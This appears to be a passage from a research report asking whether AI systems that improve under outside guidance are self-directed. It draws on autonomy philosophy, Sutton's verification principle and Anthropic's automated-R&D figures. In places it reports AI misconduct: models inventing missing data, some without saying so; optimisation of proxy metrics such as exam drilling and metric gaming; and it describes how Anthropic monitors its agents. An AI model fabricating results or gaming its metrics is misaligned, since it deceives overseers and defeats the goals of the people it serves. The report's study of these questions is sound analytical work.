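| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Hiding the score cut the multiplier by half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the score as they worked, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also had it hidden.

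The models coped partly by creating their own guidance. In almost every attempt, they built an evaluation set to measure their progress. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed was in the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the real score badly. A model's own evaluation therefore helps only if the model has a good idea of what the real evaluation measures.

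A missing score probably explains only part of the gap between the two studies. Even with the score hidden, people had already chosen a problem that an experiment could make progress on, and a single number still defined success, whereas the agents that wrote papers had to decide what would count as a result. A bad experiment also does less harm on TasteVal than in a paper, where it can undermine the conclusion. On TasteVal, it uses up some processor time, but the model can still submit its earlier best.

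A lack of original ideas doesn't clearly distinguish the two studies. Jaffe and Sherburn used a language model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how new their methods were. None contained a component absent from the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The experts did better at judging evidence. The strongest of them measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

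TasteVal does not test skill at choosing problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn say their forecasts are upper bounds if that skill improves more slowly than the others. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing it by giving agents a published paper as a starting point and letting them choose what to test.

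## Does outside guidance mean that the improvement is not self-directed?

Most ways of getting better answers from a fixed model depend on something outside it, such as an answer key, an interpreter or a prompt. It is tempting to conclude that the model isn't really improving itself. As an argument, this has two premises:

1. Dependence: a fixed model gains from extra computation only under outside guidance.
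2. Exclusion: improvement under outside guidance is not self-directed.
3. Therefore, a fixed model's gains from extra computation are not self-directed.

The conclusion follows only if "outside guidance" means the same thing in both premises.

### Which kind of outside guidance?

Outside guidance could mean information that reaches the model from outside its weights at run time. If only information about which answers are good counts, the premise that the improvement depends on outside guidance is false. Power sampling uses only the model's own probabilities, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero rechecks its algebra without anyone telling it that something is wrong. A defender of the argument could also count the question, the sampling program and the instruction to revise as guidance. The premise would then be true but trivial, since any system that answers a question has received one.

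If "outside guidance" instead means guidance that a person directly supplies, the dependence premise fails again, because an interpreter or a proof checker can test millions of attempts that no person sees.

The remaining possibility is that the guidance is external in origin. In that case, the dependence premise is close to true. A language model's weights reflect human text and, often, human-written graders. Even the networks that started with random weights and learned from self-generated programs had a reward that people chose. But the exclusion premise would then mean that nothing with outside origins can be self-directed, including any person who was taught by others.

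### Two people with the same teacher

Suppose a woman decides to learn Spanish and hires a teacher. A soldier takes lessons from the same teacher because the army ordered him to. They make the same mistakes and hear the same corrections. She chose the language, can swap the textbook for films, and will stop when she thinks she speaks well enough. The army makes all these decisions for the soldier. Her learning is more self-directed than his, and outside information can't explain the difference because they both get the same information.

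Similarly, a chemist can't find out just by thinking whether a new compound survives heating, so she has to heat some. If she refused to look at the result, she would know less about the compound and be no more in charge of her research.

People have more control over their guidance than models do. A human learner can doubt a teacher and look for another, whereas a model in a typical harness receives whatever feedback the harness sends. This difference concerns who controls the guidance, not where it comes from. The comparison with human learners therefore refutes the premise that outside guidance rules out self-direction, but it doesn't show that any AI system directs itself.

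### Goal, method, judgement and acceptance

A more useful question is which parts of the improvement a system directs. There are at least four:

- The goal is what counts as worth achieving, such as speaking Spanish.
- The method is how to pursue it, such as watching films.
- The judgement of success is whether an attempt worked, which an exam might decide.
- The decision to accept a change is whether to keep the new method.

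A change can be judged an improvement and still not be accepted. The woman may get better exam results from films but return to the textbook because films take too long. In software, a reviewer can refuse to add a program to the product even if it passes every test.

Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by who validates a change. In "human-in-the-loop" systems, a person reviews each change. In "human-on-the-loop" systems, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Closed-loop systems generate, validate and apply their own changes without human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed describe human-on-the-loop systems.

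They acknowledge that their classification takes the goal as given. A closed loop could run for a year without human review and still pursue a goal that somebody else chose.

They also divide the choice of research questions into two tasks. One is to judge whether a proposed question is sound and worth the resources, which is a form of verification that researchers can test models on. SoundnessBench, for example, reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and compares models' verdicts with reviewers' soundness scores. The twelve frontier models tested were consistently too optimistic.

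The other task is to come up with the questions, and to notice when an old one has stopped being worth answering. Chen and colleagues argue that this comes before verification, because a verifier needs a question to work on. They use the term "frame lock-in" for the failure in which a system with reliable signals keeps getting better at something that no longer matters. Frame lock-in wouldn't show up in the numbers that a loop already tracks, unlike falling accuracy or repetitive output. For example, a system could keep proving correct lemmas that nobody needs, and its proof checker would accept them all.

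### Does it matter how a standard was acquired?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero checks its work because training rewarded it for matching an answer key. One can ask whether the standard it applies is now its own. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, who also act on values they got from others. Those who study personal autonomy disagree about whether the answer depends on a person's present state or on their history.

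Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) argues that people also have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so when he takes the drug anyway, he is like a bystander to his own action. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton". In his view, whether a desire is a person's own depends on whether they endorse it now, not on how they came to endorse it.

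On this account, self-direction would depend on whether the system can assess its standard and whether that assessment affects what it does, not on whether the standard came from training. R1-Zero assesses its algebra, but nothing in DeepSeek's description suggests that it assesses whether to aim for matching answers, so it is closer to the wanton.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) adds a condition about how a desire was formed. A desire is a person's own if they did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be able to reflect on that process without self-deception or anything else that blocks reflection. For a model, the test is whether it would reject the standard if it understood how training had produced it. One could describe the training to the model and ask, but the same training also shaped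 its reply, so its endorsement is weak evidence.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has become devoted to her work through years of her own choices. Beth hasn't, so their dean hires brainwashers, who give her Ann's values overnight. Beth would now endorse those values as much as Ann would. Mele denies that Beth is autonomous with respect to them, because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life and she can't shed the values it gave her.

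On Mele's account, the stage of training matters. Pretraining starts from random weights, so the model has no capacity to assess and revise its values that training could bypass, much as an infant has no settled values for its upbringing to override. Fine-tuning a capable model is closer to what happened to Beth, because each update changes the weights whether or not the model would agree to it. This comparison holds only if the pretrained model already had some of that capacity, and nobody has shown that it did.

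All three accounts are about people, and whether AI models have desires that they could endorse or reject is an open question. But under all three, a standard can come from outside and still be a person's own. Christman and Mele would ask how training instilled the standard, and Frankfurt would ask what the system can do with it now.

### Systems that check their own work

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set a more practical test in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He argued that an AI system can build up knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". If it can't tell whether it is working properly, a person has to check, and the system can't grow beyond what people can keep track of.

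His examples came from games. Many early chess programs followed hand-written rules for choosing moves. As the rules multiplied, they interacted in unexpected ways and the programs became unreliable. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, instead checked each move by searching ahead. But it scored positions with a formula tuned by people, which it never checked. The backgammon program TD-Gammon went further by assessing and improving its own scoring formula.

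In a note three days earlier, Sutton (2001) wrote that the essential aim of AI is to hand a system responsibility for its own decisions and organisation. He thought a better system wasn't enough, because "it matters how the system was made".

This doesn't support the argument against self-direction. TD-Gammon improved by playing games, and the rules of backgammon determined who won, so it did its own checking with information that its network didn't contain. Sutton's principle is about who does the checking, and it allows the evidence to come from outside. The principle does count against power sampling, which, like Deep Blue, doesn't do its own checking. Power sampling compares texts using probabilities that it never tests.

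In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton said that a continually learning system needs some way to tell what is right during normal use, and questioned whether language models have one. An agent that runs code gets such a signal whenever a test fails. But if its weights are fixed, it can keep what it learns only in its notes or its harness.

### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish two sources of reward. With human prejudgement, an expert rates an action before anyone knows how it turns out. A grounded reward is based on the action's consequences. A chef who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports that it tasted good provides a grounded reward. People are involved in both cases, so the distinction isn't between human and machine feedback.

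"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that a system's performance is limited when human raters judge its actions before seeing the results, because it can't discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate. A system trained on the ideas of an earlier century would also have inherited their mistakes. One trained 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms, and it would have needed experiments to get further.

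If they are right, the opposite of the exclusion premise is true in at least some cases. An agent with no outside signal can rely only on what it learned in training, including its teachers' errors. An agent with access to experimental results can discover where its teachers were wrong, so this outside guidance can make it less dependent on the people who trained it.

In the scheme Silver and Sutton sketch, the user sets a broad goal, such as "help me learn Spanish", and the agent chooses how to pursue it. A neural network turns the goal into a reward based on measurable signals, such as exam results. The user's reported satisfaction then corrects the network if it has picked the wrong signals. A little human data could in this way support a lot of autonomous learning. AlphaProof, for example, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more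 by interacting with a proof system.

A reply to them, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of their picture of future agents but strongly disputes that it is straightforward to make such agents follow human commands. The Spanish example shows why it may not be. An agent rewarded for exam results could drill the user on past papers, and the user might stay satisfied until they tried to hold a conversation in Spanish. Even a grounded signal is a stand-in for the goal, and optimising hard for a stand-in can worsen results on the goal itself, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models.

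### What "recursive self-improvement" and "leads" mean

Claims about self-improving AI often depend on how the term is defined. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026), some leading companies count any feedback from AI that goes into improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that makes the improvements fully autonomously.

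Under the looser definition, self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have long used one generation of models to write code for building the next. The stricter definition also requires the system to design its successor, and no company claims to have reached that point. Elon Musk said in March that his company xAI might fully automate the process by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

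Chen and colleagues instead base the distinction on the standard of success. They call improvement against a fixed, external evaluator "bounded self-refinement". In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the mechanism by which it improves. By this definition, a system could do all the engineering for its successor and still count as bounded if people had fixed the tests that the successor must pass.

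In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is level 4, at which the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 5, the AI would also identify the problem and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no work at that level.

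So the 26 per cent mostly measures who directs the method. The prompt still supplies the goal, and a person can still reject the result.

The figure is also uncertain. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A model that overrates how much of a task an AI did would inflate the figure, and a newer model might rate the same work differently. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, and the lack of standard methods. Outsiders can do little to check the figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

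Rating error alone probably can't explain an increase from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Anthropic has also given an example of what directing the method can involve, in which it had Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Business Standard, two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving the problem in over 800 hours of combined running time. People set the problem and defined what counted as a good answer, and the agents designed every experiment.

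### Five systems compared

The four parts make it easier to compare systems that people call self-improving. The table includes two systems that this report has not yet introduced. A-Evolve-Training ran the entire post-training (the stage after pretraining) of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. The AI Scientist takes machine-learning papers from idea to automated review for about $15 each.

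| System | Goal | Method | Judgement of success | Accepting a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | The user's question | Researchers' algorithm; the model writes the texts | The model's own probabilities | A fixed mathematical rule |
| Absolute Zero | Researchers set the reward; the model invents the tasks | The model solves the tasks; researchers chose the training algorithm | A Python interpreter | Automatic weight updates |
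| AlphaEvolve | A person | A model proposes edits to the parts a person marked | Code that a person wrote | Automatic within the search; people decide what to use |
| A-Evolve-Training | People, who also set the search space | The system proposes changes to data and training | Benchmark scores, which the system learned to distrust in part | The system |
| The AI Scientist | The system proposes ideas within a field that people chose | The system designs and runs experiments | A model-based reviewer | The system for its drafts; people for publication |

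Power sampling needs the least outside information about answers but directs almost none of its own improvement, while A-Evolve-Training used outside scores throughout and directed much more. A system can therefore rely more on outside signals and still be more self-directed, contrary to the assumption behind the argument against self-direction.

A-Evolve-Training is also the most interesting case for Frankfurt's account. Chen and colleagues report that, partway through, the system's changes were setting records on its development metric without improving its external results. The system noticed this and began to treat gains on the metric as evidence *against* a change. Its reported final score on a public leaderboard was 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry. The system came close to assessing its own standard and acting on that assessment, but it needed the external results to discover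 the problem, and it never questioned the goal of a higher score.

The AI Scientist has more control over which questions it studies than the other four systems, but it has one of the weakest judges. Automated reviewers can overrate machine-written papers. In one study that Chen and colleagues describe, the best agent's papers matched the average human submission when an automated reviewer read only the manuscripts. Human reviewers, and reviewers who also looked at the code and data, found that this result overstated the papers' quality.

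### Does the need for outside signals limit self-improvement?

Even if the argument against self-direction fails, its premise that models depend on outside signals might have practical consequences. One view is that this dependence will keep self-improvement slow or narrow. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that systems can validate their ideas in games, mathematics and coding, but that success is much harder to measure in most of the real world. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

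Human checks can also hold up the rest of the work. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a share *a* of the work becomes *s* times faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/s}$$

If AI makes 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job becomes only about nine times faster. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

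The opposing view is that automatic signals are now so easy to produce that little human involvement will remain. Wei points out that people can do some of the checking in advance. Once somebody has written an answer key for a competition problem, checking any number of proposed answers is trivial. DeepSeek used a rule to grade millions of R1-Zero's attempts in this way.

Monitoring at Anthropic is already mostly automatic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human. These systems check for safety, not research quality, but they show how small the human share of checking can be.

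The two views are less opposed than they look, because an outside signal need not come from a person. Needing a signal slows improvement only a little in software and mathematics, where checks take seconds, but slows it a lot where the signal comes from a clinical trial. Frontier AI research is somewhere in between, since the experiments that matter most may be very large training runs. Whitfill and Wu studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to test whether research labour can substitute for computing power. Chen and colleagues report that one of Whitfill and Wu's models implies that it can, which would permit rapid progress through software alone. The other model, which accounts for the scale of frontier experiments, implies that it can't.

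Removing people from the checking also shrinks the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up, which is 1 − *a* in Amdahl's formula. If AI speeds up 99 per cent of the work a hundredfold, the whole job becomes about 50 times faster. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to automate review, whether or not the automatic reviewer is good enough.

Setting a goal takes much less human time than checking every step, so people could do very little of the work and still decide what it is for. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while humans keep control of the direction. But humans can only keep that control if they find out when the work has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which the only correct response was to admit failure, and seven leading models failed it 34.2 per cent of the time. When the data for a task were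 missing, all seven made some up, and differed only in whether they said so.

A system can also stop consulting people too early without being dishonest. Lu distinguishes between learning a rule from a teacher and knowing when the teacher is no longer needed. In one set of simulations, the learner stopped consulting its teacher once its predictions had stopped changing. In 193 of 600 trials, its error rate at that point was still above the 2 per cent limit. In those trials, its predictions had stopped changing before it had seen enough of the rarer questions, and only more answers from the teacher could have revealed the mistake.
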